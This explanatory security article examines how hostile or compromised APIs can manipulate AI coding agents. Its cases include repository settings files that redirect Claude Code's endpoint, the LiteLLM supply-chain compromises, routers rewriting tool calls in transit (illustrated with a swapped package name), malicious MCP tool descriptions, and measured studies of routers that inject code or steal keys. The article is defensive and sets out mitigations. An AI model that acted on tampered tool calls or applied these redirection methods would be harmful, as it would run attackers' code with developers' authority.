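# Compromised APIs as a way to manipulate AI-driven software development

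## The APIs that AI coding tools depend on

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or an action from another. Developers have long used APIs in their software. For example, a build script downloads libraries through a package registry's API, and an online shop charges cards through a payment company's API. AI coding tools depend on APIs more heavily than most software because the language model that writes the code usually runs on another company's computers, so the tool has to reach it over the network. The tool also gets documentation, bug reports, source code and third-party libraries through APIs. An attacker who controls one of these services, impersonates it or holds a key to it may be able to change the code a tool writes, or the commands it runs, without first breaking into the developer's machine.

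Most of these services ask for an API key, a long string of characters that the tool sends with each request. The service uses the key to work out which account to bill and what to permit. An API key is normally a bearer credential, meaning it works for whoever holds it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original until the owner revokes the key. The key's scope limits what a thief can do with the copy, on which resources, for how long and from where.

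### The agent loop

A coding agent is a program that sends a development task to a language model and carries out the file edits and commands that the model returns. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the open-source OpenCode. The model itself only produces text, so it requests actions such as opening a file or running a test through tool calls, which are structured passages that name an action and its arguments. The agent executes each call and sends the result back to the model.

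An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, went through the cycle for the command-line version of Codex:

1. Codex builds a request out of its standing instructions, a list of the tools on offer, a few facts about the machine (the working directory, for instance) and the developer's message. It sends the request to an endpoint, which is the network address of the model's API, with a header for the credential.
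2. The server at that address turns the request into a prompt, runs the model and streams the output back.
3. The output either answers the developer or contains a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command that prints a file.
4. Codex executes the tool call.
5. Codex appends the result to the conversation and sends a new request. The cycle ends when the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it, and a single task can run to hundreds of calls before that happens.

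Some of Codex's design choices matter for security. Codex resends the conversation with every request because OpenAI wanted each request to stand on its own. Anyone who receives one request late in a session therefore gets most of the files the agent has opened and the command output it has collected, except for anything Codex has since compressed to save room. Codex also reads the API endpoint from a configuration file and works with any service that implements the same API, whoever runs it.

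### One bug fix and the services behind it

Suppose an online shop shows the wrong delivery date to customers in other time zones, and a colleague has filed a bug report. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug, replace the shop's home-made date code with a maintained library, and open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review and merge the change.

The first API in this example belongs to an extension marketplace. Weeks earlier, the developer installed the agent as a code editor extension, which the editor downloaded from the marketplace and updates from there. The API returns a program that runs with the developer's permissions before any model is involved.

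To read the bug report, the agent calls an MCP server. This is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server then calls the issue tracker's API, often with its own credential, and returns the text of the report. Looking up the new date library's documentation works in much the same way. The agent adds all of this text to the conversation it sends to the model. Some of the agent's protections do not apply to MCP servers. Bolin points out that the sandbox Codex puts around shell commands does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A server can also change its list of tools during a session.

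A coding agent may send requests straight to a model provider or through a router, a service that reads and forwards requests and responses between agents and providers. Routers are also called relays, proxies or gateways. Companies use them to keep their API keys in one place, switch between models and fall back on a second provider when the first is down. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists individuals' reasons for using them as lower prices, easier payment and access to models unavailable in their region.

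*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The agent sends the request with a key issued by the router's operator. The router picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, passes the answer back and counts the tokens for billing. Encryption protects the connections from agent to router and from router to provider, but the router has to decrypt the traffic in between, so it can read the prompts, source code, tool calls and any credentials they contain. The agent cannot tell whether the answer it receives is the one the provider sent. Providers could in principle sign their responses, but *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found no provider that enforces a cryptographic check between the agent and the model.

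Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each step takes one or more turns of the loop, so each passes through the model's API (and the router, if there is one). The files don't leave the project folder in any other way.

Adding the date library depends on the package registry. The model supplies a package name, the agent runs an install command, and a package manager downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. Many package managers let a package run its own code during installation, so a wrong name can cause harm before anyone uses the library.

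The last service is the code host, which stores the shared repository. The agent uses the host's API to upload its changes and open the pull request, with a token that belongs to the developer or the organisation. The cloud version of Codex, for example, works with repositories on GitHub and GitLab, and Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that teams can give it credentials that expire automatically. The change then moves through the rest of the development pipeline, the path from a developer's request through code, tests, review and build to published software.

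So a small repair has involved seven kinds of service: a marketplace, an MCP server, an issue tracker or documentation site, a router, a model provider, a registry and a code host. The developer consciously chose perhaps two or three of them.

### Four ways an API can be compromised

"Compromised API" can mean that the operator is hostile, that someone has broken into an honest operator's service, that the tool is set to the wrong address, or that someone else has the API key. These cases give an attacker quite different powers.

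| Case | Can the attacker read the developer's traffic? | Can the attacker change responses? | Can the attacker act in the developer's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, wherever a key the operator holds or sees in traffic works |
| Break-in at the service | Stored logs, or live traffic, depending on how far the attacker got | Only with control over the software that handles responses | Yes, if the service stores usable keys |
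| Wrong address | Yes, everything the tool sends there | Yes | Yes, if the tool sends a working key along |
| Key in someone else's hands | No, only what the key itself opens | No, unless the key can alter something the agent later reads | Yes, within the key's scope |

Almost all the evidence on hostile operators comes from routers, because the main studies assume an honest provider. The evidence on how common hostile operators are is mixed. Liu and colleagues found nine of 428 routers injecting malicious code, while Wu and colleagues confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses from 20 relays.

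Attackers can break into a router even if its operator intends to forward every request faithfully. Wu and colleagues point to a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, that could expose the credentials it stores. An attacker who obtains only the database gets keys and old conversations, but one who controls the running software has everything a hostile operator would have.

If a coding tool has the wrong address for an API, the legitimate service may never receive the tool's requests, or may receive them only after an attacker has read them, even when the service itself is working properly. The attacker needs to change only one setting, because an agent such as Codex accepts any endpoint that implements the right API.

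Unlike the other compromises, a stolen key to a model provider lets a thief run up a bill but does not by itself let them see the owner's sessions or alter the answers in them. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key to see what would happen, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens of output from GPT-5.4 and run more than seven Codex sessions. Such fraud is expensive, but it does not put bad code in the owner's product. If a stolen key gives write access to a code host or package registry, however, the thief can change files that the owner's agent will read or software that the owner publishes.

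Two properties help distinguish the cases. Endpoint identity means that a tool connects to the service its owner intended. Response integrity means that the agent receives the response the provider's model produced. A wrong address breaks endpoint identity and usually lets the attacker break response integrity as well. A hostile router leaves endpoint identity intact, since the developer chose that router, but can still break response integrity. A stolen key need not affect either property, and a defence that checks only addresses and responses will miss it.

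Real attacks can move from one case to another. For example, an attacker who diverts an agent to a false endpoint for an hour may obtain a key that works for months.

### Prompt injection, malicious packages and backdoored models

Three better-known attacks overlap with this one, and existing classifications do not always separate them. For example, OWASP, a community project that ranks software security risks, has one category for prompt injection and another that covers "compromised plugins, APIs, or dependencies", according to the summary in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026).

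Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. A stranger who writes such text in a comment on a legitimate issue tracker has not compromised an API, because the tracker still returns exactly what it stores. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that prompt injection influences what the model produces, whereas a router can change the model's answer afterwards. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that hide instructions in the descriptions of their tools. This counts as both prompt injection and a compromised API, since the attacker runs the API that delivers the instructions.

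A malicious package is harmful code that someone publishes in a registry, often under a name one typing error away from a popular library's. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) lists this naming trick among the ways to get malicious code into systems built on language models. The registry itself may be working as designed. LiteLLM is again the borderline case. Fu and colleagues note that in March 2026 two malicious versions of it appeared on PyPI, the main registry for Python, and harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. These were clearly malicious packages, but for a team that ran LiteLLM as its router, the attack was also a break-in at an API, because the team's keys and model traffic both passed through the malicious software.

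A backdoored model has harmful behaviour trained into it, which may appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The provider's API can return such a model's output unaltered, and the output can still be harmful. The case is harder to classify when a router secretly sends requests for a reputable model to a backdoored one. Nobody edits the answer in transit, but it doesn't come from the model the developer requested, so response integrity has failed and the fault lies with the router as much as the model. A relay operator can make this substitution, according to Wu and colleagues, and comparing answers can reveal a difference from the official service without identifying which model ran.

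### Why agents raise the stakes

Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines in the editor, and the developer read them before accepting, so they could catch a tampered suggestion. An agent executes the tool call first, and a person may review the result later or not at all.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run any command the developer could run in the terminal, including package managers and system utilities. A tool call that a coding agent executes thus "carries the same authority as the developer", as Xie and colleagues put it. An attacker who can alter responses can therefore act in the developer's name without a stolen key, because an altered tool call can run on the developer's own machine with whatever credentials are stored there. The damage may also be impossible to undo. Claude Code keeps snapshots of the files it edits, but Anthropic warns that these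 do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

An agent's settings determine how its actions are checked before they run. In a high-autonomy mode, a coding agent executes actions without asking the developer each time. This mode is called `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code, Full Access in Codex, and Run Everything in Cursor. Claude Code also has a manual mode that asks before every file edit and shell command, and an automatic mode in which a classifier, a second program, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in automatic mode by default. This is safer than no review, but the developer no longer approves each command by default.

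There is limited direct evidence for Fu and colleagues' claim that most users run agents at the highest level of autonomy. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy services and found 401 sessions already running autonomously among the traffic that reached them, along with 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. People whose traffic ends up at an unsecured relay are probably less careful than the average developer, so these numbers are weak evidence about everyone else. They do show that some people run autonomous agents through untrustworthy intermediaries, which is a dangerous combination.

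### How many developers this concerns

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Ninety per cent used a coding agent at work at least once a week and 68 per cent every day, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026). Claude Code led with 39 per cent, up from 18 per cent in January, followed by GitHub Copilot at 21, Codex at 16 and Cursor at 12. Respondents reported that, on average, about 47 per cent of their work code was generated entirely by agents. This figure is rough because JetBrains calculated it from the midpoints of broad answer bands, as ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026) explains. JetBrains also has a commercial interest in the subject because it has its own product for supervising agents, which Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding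 agents at work* describes.

Vendors' user counts have risen quickly. OpenAI reported on 2 June 2026 that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers (*Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). By 21 August the head of Codex was claiming 20 million, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). The same article cites internal OpenAI data that put the total for the company's coding and office-work agents together at about 20 million, so the number of people who write software with Codex is probably much lower.

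Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of developers who work through a router. Fu and colleagues give some indirect indicators in their 2026 paper but don't say when they collected them. LiteLLM had over 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software, and New API, another open-source router, had 1.25 million. OpenRouter, a commercial service, offered more than 400 models from over 60 providers. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. The number of developers per router also varies, as one company's router may serve a single developer or several thousand.

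## How a coding tool comes to trust the wrong endpoint

Endpoint identity fails when a coding agent sends its prompts and API key to a service the agent's owner did not intend, then acts on that service's responses. The owner is whoever is entitled to decide where the agent sends its data. That is the developer on a personal laptop and usually the employer on a work machine.

An attacker can make a coding tool trust the wrong endpoint without compromising the model provider or breaking any encryption. They can use a settings file inside a repository to change the address the tool connects to, break into a company's router and change where it forwards requests, or replace the router's software before the company installs it. Researchers or affected companies documented all three methods between 2025 and 2026.

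### What an encrypted connection guarantees

It is tempting to think that an encrypted connection to the model is a safe one. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The agent encrypts what it sends, so nobody on the network between the agent and the server can read or change it.
2. Before sending anything, the agent checks the server's certificate, which shows that the server's operator controls the domain name in the configured address.
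3. The configured address is the one the owner intended.
4. The server at that address passes requests and answers on unaltered.

The first two premises normally hold, but encryption does nothing to support the other two. Anyone, including an attacker, can get a certificate for a domain they control, often free and within minutes. The certificate proves that the server owns the name in the agent's settings, but not that the name is the right one. An agent with an attacker's address in its settings will therefore find a valid certificate, open an encrypted connection and send the key.

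The fourth premise fails whenever a router is dishonest or compromised, because the router decrypts the traffic and the agent cannot check the answers.

### A company gateway, a discount reseller and a local proxy

Endpoint identity can hold even when the address isn't the model provider's own. If a company runs a router and sets its developers' agents to use it, endpoint identity holds between agent and router because the company intended that connection. But the router has its own list of provider addresses. Endpoint identity must also hold for those connections, which a developer's machine can't check.

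A discount reseller also passes the test if the developer typed in its address on purpose, even if its router is hostile. It no longer passes if the developer saves that address in a shared project file, because colleagues who open the project then send their prompts to a company they never picked.

A local proxy is a program on the developer's own machine that sits between the agent and the model. In *Caught in the Hook* (2026), Donenfeld and Vanunu, researchers at the security company Check Point, describe setting one up to watch Claude Code's traffic. They changed the model address to that of their proxy and could then read every request, including the API key. Endpoint identity was intact because they had set the address themselves, but it would not have been if a stranger had made the same change. A defender therefore needs to know who set the address as well as what it is.

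### Settings files that arrive with the code

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the project folder, so teammates who download the repository get the same setup. Anyone who can get a change into the repository can therefore alter how the agent runs on other people's machines.

Donenfeld and Vanunu found that this file could set the model's address. When a developer started Claude Code in a new folder, it showed a prompt asking whether they trusted the folder, but it sent several requests to the configured address before they answered. These requests seemed to include file names and recent commit messages, and every one carried the developer's full API key. To steal the key, an attacker only had to persuade a developer to download a repository and start Claude Code in it.

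The researchers showed that they could steal the API key. They did not demonstrate altering answers, though a server that receives an agent's requests can also reply to them. Anthropic lets teams group API keys into workspaces, and uploaded files belong to the workspace rather than to one key, so with a single key the researchers could read and delete files that other people had uploaded, and add their own.

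The same settings file could also make Claude Code start programs. A project can list MCP servers, and Claude Code starts each one by running a command from the list. Two settings allowed a project to approve its own servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the command ran before they could read the trust prompt. A developer could end up with a stranger's code running on their machine and an agent connected to a tool server they had never approved.

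The remaining flaw involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session, such as formatting code after each edit. A hook in the test repository ran as soon as the researchers accepted the trust prompt. The prompt implied that Claude Code would ask again before executing anything, so a developer who clicked "yes" could not have known that this would also run the hook.

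| What a repository could do | Identifier | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run hook commands once the developer accepted the prompt | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Start MCP servers before the developer answered the prompt | CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| Send requests and the API key to another address before the developer answered the prompt | CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

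Two of the three flaws have CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. TechRadar also counts two. The hooks flaw has only a GitHub advisory number. The official records match Check Point's timeline. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) covers versions before 1.0.111 and describes code that ran before the user accepted the trust prompt, which fits the MCP flaw but not the hooks flaw. An assessment attached to that record the day it was published listed no known exploitation. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026) covers the address flaw in versions before 2.0.65.

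GitHub scored the address flaw 5.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for CVE-2025-59536. For the lower score, GitHub assumed that the flaw affects only the vulnerable system. That is hard to reconcile with Check Point's finding that a stolen key gave access to a whole team's files, so a team that ranks its repairs by score would probably have fixed this flaw too late.

Since Anthropic's fixes, Claude Code no longer sends API requests or starts a project's MCP servers until the developer has accepted the trust prompt, which now warns more plainly that commands may run. This protects a developer who reads the prompt and declines. But Donenfeld and Vanunu describe no limit on which address a project may set, so a developer who accepts out of habit may also accept a stranger's endpoint. An automated build server may have nobody to read the prompt.

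A pinned address deals with this better than a prompt does. The organisation sets the model's address where a repository's files cannot override it, and a firewall rule blocks the agent from connecting to any other model endpoint. The firewall rule is worth having even if the setting seems secure, because it still works if a bug makes the tool load its settings in the wrong order. The drawback is some administration whenever a team has a good reason to use a different router. Donenfeld and Vanunu also recommend reviewing changes to settings files as strictly as changes to code, since reviewers tend to regard those files as harmless.

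### Changed routing inside a company gateway

Pinning the agent's address protects only the connection to the router. The router's own configuration matches each model name an agent may request with a provider's address and a key. Someone who can edit that configuration can redirect requests for a particular model to their own server. Every agent in the company still has the correct router address and receives the same valid certificate, so nothing on the developers' machines looks wrong.

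LiteLLM, the open-source router, lets administrators change its settings through an API while it is running. OSV's *LiteLLM*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, records that the call for updating these settings did not check whether the caller was an administrator. Any logged-in user could therefore change the router's configuration and redirect a company's model traffic. They could also attach their own code to the router or take over a more privileged account. Version 1.83.0 restricted the call to administrators.

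Even after upgrading to 1.83.0, an ordinary user could still take control of the router. In June 2026 Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* described a chain of three more flaws that let a low-privilege user gain administrator rights and then run code on the server. According to The Hacker News (2026), the full chain exposed the router's master key, the keys for every configured provider, and all prompts and responses passing through the router. If the router managed connections to MCP servers, the attacker could get the credentials for those too. Version 1.83.14, released on 2 May, contained the complete fix.

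Obsidian Security considers control of the traffic more serious than the ability to read it, because the router sits between the agent and the model. This seems right for coding agents in particular. A company can replace stolen keys once it learns of the theft, but altered answers may already have run as commands on developers' machines or become code in its products.

LiteLLM (2026) disclosed another flaw, fixed in version 1.84.0, that could let attackers without an account use management functions if a deployment met three conditions. A company that had carefully limited its user accounts could still have been exposed.

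People are certainly looking for routers to take over. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* (2026) reports that decoy servers the company ran from February to June 2026 received about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administration API, about 1,000 of them to the function for changing settings. These figures show interest in the technique, but not how many companies have had their traffic rerouted, because automated scanners can send many requests without succeeding.

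The specific remedy is to lock the router's administration:

- Make the administration API reachable only from an internal network.
- Keep administrator accounts separate from the keys that agents use.
- Require a second person to approve any change to the routing.
- Let the router connect only to the addresses of approved providers.

The last rule pins the connection that isn't visible from developers' machines, so a routing entry with an attacker's address fails. Pinning doesn't help once an attacker can run code on the router, because that code can alter the genuine provider's answers on their way back, so the company also has to install security fixes quickly.

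LiteLLM argues that a public patch now shows attackers with AI agents how to exploit the flaw it fixes, so it plans to release fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry first and publish them later. Customers with access to the registry will be safer in the meantime, but everyone else will be running software with a flaw that LiteLLM has already fixed for those customers.

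### Gateway software replaced at its source

In the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, the attackers put malicious code into the software and companies installed it themselves, so the attackers did not have to break into any company's router. They appear to have reached LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source vulnerability scanner.

- **Late February:** An intruder exploited a misconfigured automated workflow in the Trivy project and stole an access token, according to Trend Micro (2026).
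- **1 March:** Aqua disclosed the theft and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.
- **19 March:** A group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 release tags for Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. Projects that asked for a familiar version by its tag now received the attackers' version.
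- **24 March:** LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy without specifying an exact version. The malicious code took the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reconstructs it.
- **24 March, 10:39 UTC:** LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on PyPI. They stayed there for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

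The LiteLLM compromise likely began with Trivy, but this is not fully established. LiteLLM says only that it believes so. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* effectively ruled out the other obvious explanation, a weakness in LiteLLM's own GitHub workflows, but could not confirm which machine or session the attackers took the credentials from.

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that both compromised versions of LiteLLM carried malicious code in the file that runs its router. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The code collected passwords and keys for remote servers, cloud accounts, code repositories and databases. StepSecurity also lists the files where developers commonly keep API keys. The malware could spread through a company's server cluster and leave a backdoor.

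Security researcher Callum McMahon found the malware after the package crashed inside the Cursor code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Snyk says the machine ran out of memory. Luck therefore played a large part in the discovery, and better-written malware might have stayed available much longer.

The attack did a lot of damage in forty minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. The data linked to a company might be only one employee's password or a login for an outside service, so finding its domain in the archive doesn't mean that attackers got into its central systems.

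These accounts describe the theft of credentials, not tampering with models' answers. But for any team running the malicious router, the endpoint still wasn't what the team thought it was. The agents had the right address, the certificate was valid and the routing settings were correct, but the team was unknowingly running someone else's program instead of LiteLLM's.

### The October compromise and the limits of signing

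LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. The changes listed in IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* include signed software images and a rule that only an account tied to one particular office laptop could publish. Even so, LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0.

In its first updates, the company suggested that the attacker had found access tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. LiteLLM later marked parts of those updates as inaccurate or incomplete and published a full analysis on 23 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises that analysis. In May someone at LiteLLM had committed a master key for an experimental agent platform to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10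 October the attacker used it to get into the platform and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the malicious release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

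Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for just under two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, though there were probably fewer victims because of repeat downloads. The malware again stole credentials, and this time it also looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

The standard advice is to pin releases, which means installing one exact version, and to verify where they came from. Pinning worked in both attacks. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components. In October, anyone who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM was safe, but anyone who pulled the image labelled `latest` or `main-stable` during the exposure window got the malicious build. The publisher can move these labels, which look like version names, to a different build at any time.

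Comparing PyPI versions with the releases in LiteLLM's GitHub repository would have helped in March, when two versions on PyPI had no matching release. In October, a customer who checked the signature on the malicious image would have found it valid, because LiteLLM's own systems had produced it. But the build record listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm, so a check that compared the recorded source with the expected one could have stopped the installation.

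Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. An attacker who controls the release process can still use it to sign a malicious build.

Pinning can also leave security flaws unfixed. A team that had stayed on a version before 1.83.0 to avoid malicious releases would have kept the flaw that let ordinary users change the router's settings. For routine updates, a short waiting period is a reasonable compromise. PyPI quarantined both sets of malicious packages within two hours, so a team that waited a day before installing anything new would have avoided them. For an urgent security fix, waiting a day may be riskier than installing it immediately, so someone has to compare the new release with its source before installing it.

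## How a router can change a model's answer

A router can deliver a response that differs from what the model wrote, even when a team has chosen the router deliberately, installed the genuine software and entered every address correctly. This is a failure of response integrity, the property that an agent receives the response the provider's model produced.

Comparing bytes is too strict a test of whether a router has changed a model's answer. Luo, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) that honest routers reorder fields and change spacing when they repackage a response, and Wu and colleagues treat conversion between API formats as normal service. For a coding agent, the useful test is whether the delivered response leads to the same actions, with the same arguments and in the same order, as the original would.

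### Where the two encrypted connections meet

A router sits between two encrypted connections, so it decrypts each response into readable text in its memory, then re-encrypts it under a different key. If the router's software edits the text in between, the new encryption protects the edited version as well as it would the original.

The router needs to read part of each message to learn which model the agent wants and to count tokens for billing. It doesn't need to see the tool calls, but they travel in the same readable message. Luo and colleagues argue that people who accept a router agree to let it read their traffic, but not to let it alter what their agents execute. The current design does not enforce that distinction.

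Routers also connect to other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of Liu and colleagues' router study, repeats their example of such a chain. A developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. Every business in the chain can read and change the traffic. The developer's settings contain only the reseller's address, and an honest business in the chain cannot tell whether another has already altered a message.

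Liu and colleagues also cite the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM as a case of malicious code reaching all of a router's traffic. They attribute the attack to dependency confusion, which makes a build fetch an attacker's public package instead of a private one with the same name. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* repeats this attribution. The attribution seems to be mistaken, since the reconstructions published after the attack point to a stolen publishing token.

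### The text a developer reads and the call an agent executes

Luo and colleagues write a response as r = (x, c), where x is the explanation the developer reads and c contains the tool calls, their arguments, and control fields such as the one that marks why the model stopped. The agent's next action is exec(c), which does not depend on x.

The notation auth<sub>S</sub>(c) = 1 means that c really came from the model S. On a direct connection, nobody sits between the model and the agent, so the agent can reasonably run exec(c) without checking where c came from. With a router in the path, the agent receives r′ = (x′, c′) and still runs exec(c′) without checking.

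The online shop with the wrong delivery dates is a harmless example. Suppose the model picks a date library and sends the agent an instruction to install it. The package names here are invented.

| Part of the response | What the model produced | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Text (x) | "I'll add the date library and run the tests again." | "I'll add the date library and run the tests again." |
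| Tool (in c) | Install a package | Install a package |
| Argument (in c) | `example-dates` | `example-date` |

The router has changed only one letter of c. The developer finds nothing odd in the explanation because the model wrote it. The agent accepts the call because the tool exists and the argument has the right form, and the registry receives an ordinary request for a package it holds. If an attacker has published a malicious package under the changed name, its code can run during installation. The package may also stay on the machine and be used in later sessions. The model might notice the wrong name when the agent reports the result, but that report also passes through the router, which could alter it.

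Changing only x would do much less. A false explanation can mislead a person, but nothing happens until that person acts on it.

The split has exceptions. Luo et al. acknowledge that some agents execute code the model writes inside its text, so for those agents part of x serves the same function as c. A developer who reads the tool call as well as the explanation might also catch the altered name. That is a good reason to keep approval prompts on, though one missing letter is easy to overlook after a hundred routine approvals. Luo et al. and Fu et al. both tested ways to make altered responses harder to notice.

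Liu and colleagues tested whether real agents would accept altered calls by building a tampering router and sending 1,000 requests for each type of attack through Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw, another open-source agent. None of the four verified that a response came from the model. The agents recognised the format of every altered command as valid, and that of 99.6 per cent of the altered package names. These figures cover only the format, and a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the action.

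### Why this is neither eavesdropping nor prompt injection

An attacker on a public wireless network can also intercept traffic between an agent and a model, but that traffic is encrypted. To read or change it, the attacker has to break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack the network's routing. A router's operator can read and change the traffic without doing any of this, because the developer chose to send it through the router by entering the router's address. Stronger encryption and stricter certificate checks therefore don't protect against the operator.

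Prompt injection has to get past a model trained to refuse harmful requests. A router can replace the tool call after the model has written it, so that training doesn't affect the call the client receives.

Luo and colleagues compared prompt injection with response rewriting on the Agent Security Bench, a set of test tasks for agents in ten kinds of job. Across five models, malicious instructions placed directly in the prompt redirected the agent on 42.6 per cent of tasks, and instructions hidden in material the agent read did so on 28.1 per cent. Rewriting the response after the model had finished worked on 89.1 per cent. They warn that these rates are not directly comparable, because injection works only if the model follows the malicious instructions, while rewriting bypasses the model. The results still matter to anyone who chose a model for its resistance to prompt injection, since that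 resistance does not protect against a dishonest router.

If an agent runs a malicious command, its log contains the response it received, which looks much the same whether an attacker manipulated the model into producing the command or changed the model's answer in transit. Investigators would need the provider's record of what the model produced to tell which happened.

### Tests of 428 routers

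Liu and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of malicious routers in April 2026. They bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, on Xianyu (another Chinese marketplace) and from shops hosted on Shopify. They collected another 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes how they tested each router:

1. They registered an account and obtained a key.
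2. They connected a coding agent in a sandbox and gave it a random selection of tasks, some of their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line exercises. The tasks produced ordinary shell commands, package installations and file changes.
3. They executed every tool call that came back, while the sandbox watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
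4. A separate analysis agent reviewed whatever the sandbox had flagged and classed it as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers also let canary credentials pass through the routers. A canary credential is a planted key with no legitimate use, so any use of it reveals a thief. They used Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys as canaries and also planted the private key to an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet holding less than 50 dollars.

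| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code injected into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injection only under certain conditions (included in the row above) | 0 | 2 |
| Later use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The rows can't be added to get the total number of bad routers, because the eight include the two conditional injectors, and a router that injected code could also have stolen keys. Fu and colleagues count 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently by adding the wallet theft to the 17 AWS cases.

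The researchers counted an injection only if the router had replaced a command or package with one that an attacker controlled. They counted a planted AWS key only if somebody later used it, so they would have missed a router that copied every key and stored them for later. The true numbers could well be higher. The use of a key also doesn't prove that the router's own operator took it, since a business further along the chain could have taken it too.

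Of the two conditional injectors, one injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other altered only sessions that appeared to run in high-autonomy mode, and only if the project was written in Rust or Go. A developer who sent ten requests to the first router would have missed the injection, as would a careful tester who sent hundreds of requests to the second from a Python project. Liu and colleagues concede that other routers may have had conditions their tests never met. A clean test is therefore weak evidence that a router never alters responses.

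### A leaked key and a set of decoys

Liu and colleagues ran two further studies of how real developers' traffic ends up with strangers. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent. Other people used the key to run Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several other credentials.

The provider's logs did not always show who was using the key. It could have been a router operator, a reseller in a longer chain, or an unrelated person. If it was an operator or a reseller, their customers' prompts and code were passing through a stranger's account. A leaked key can therefore expose the people who end up using it, as well as run up a bill for its owner.

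For the second study, the researchers set up decoy routers. Some ran on 20 web domains and had a known vulnerability, and others ran at 20 network addresses and had weak passwords. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of these attempts were probably scanning, which any exposed server attracts.

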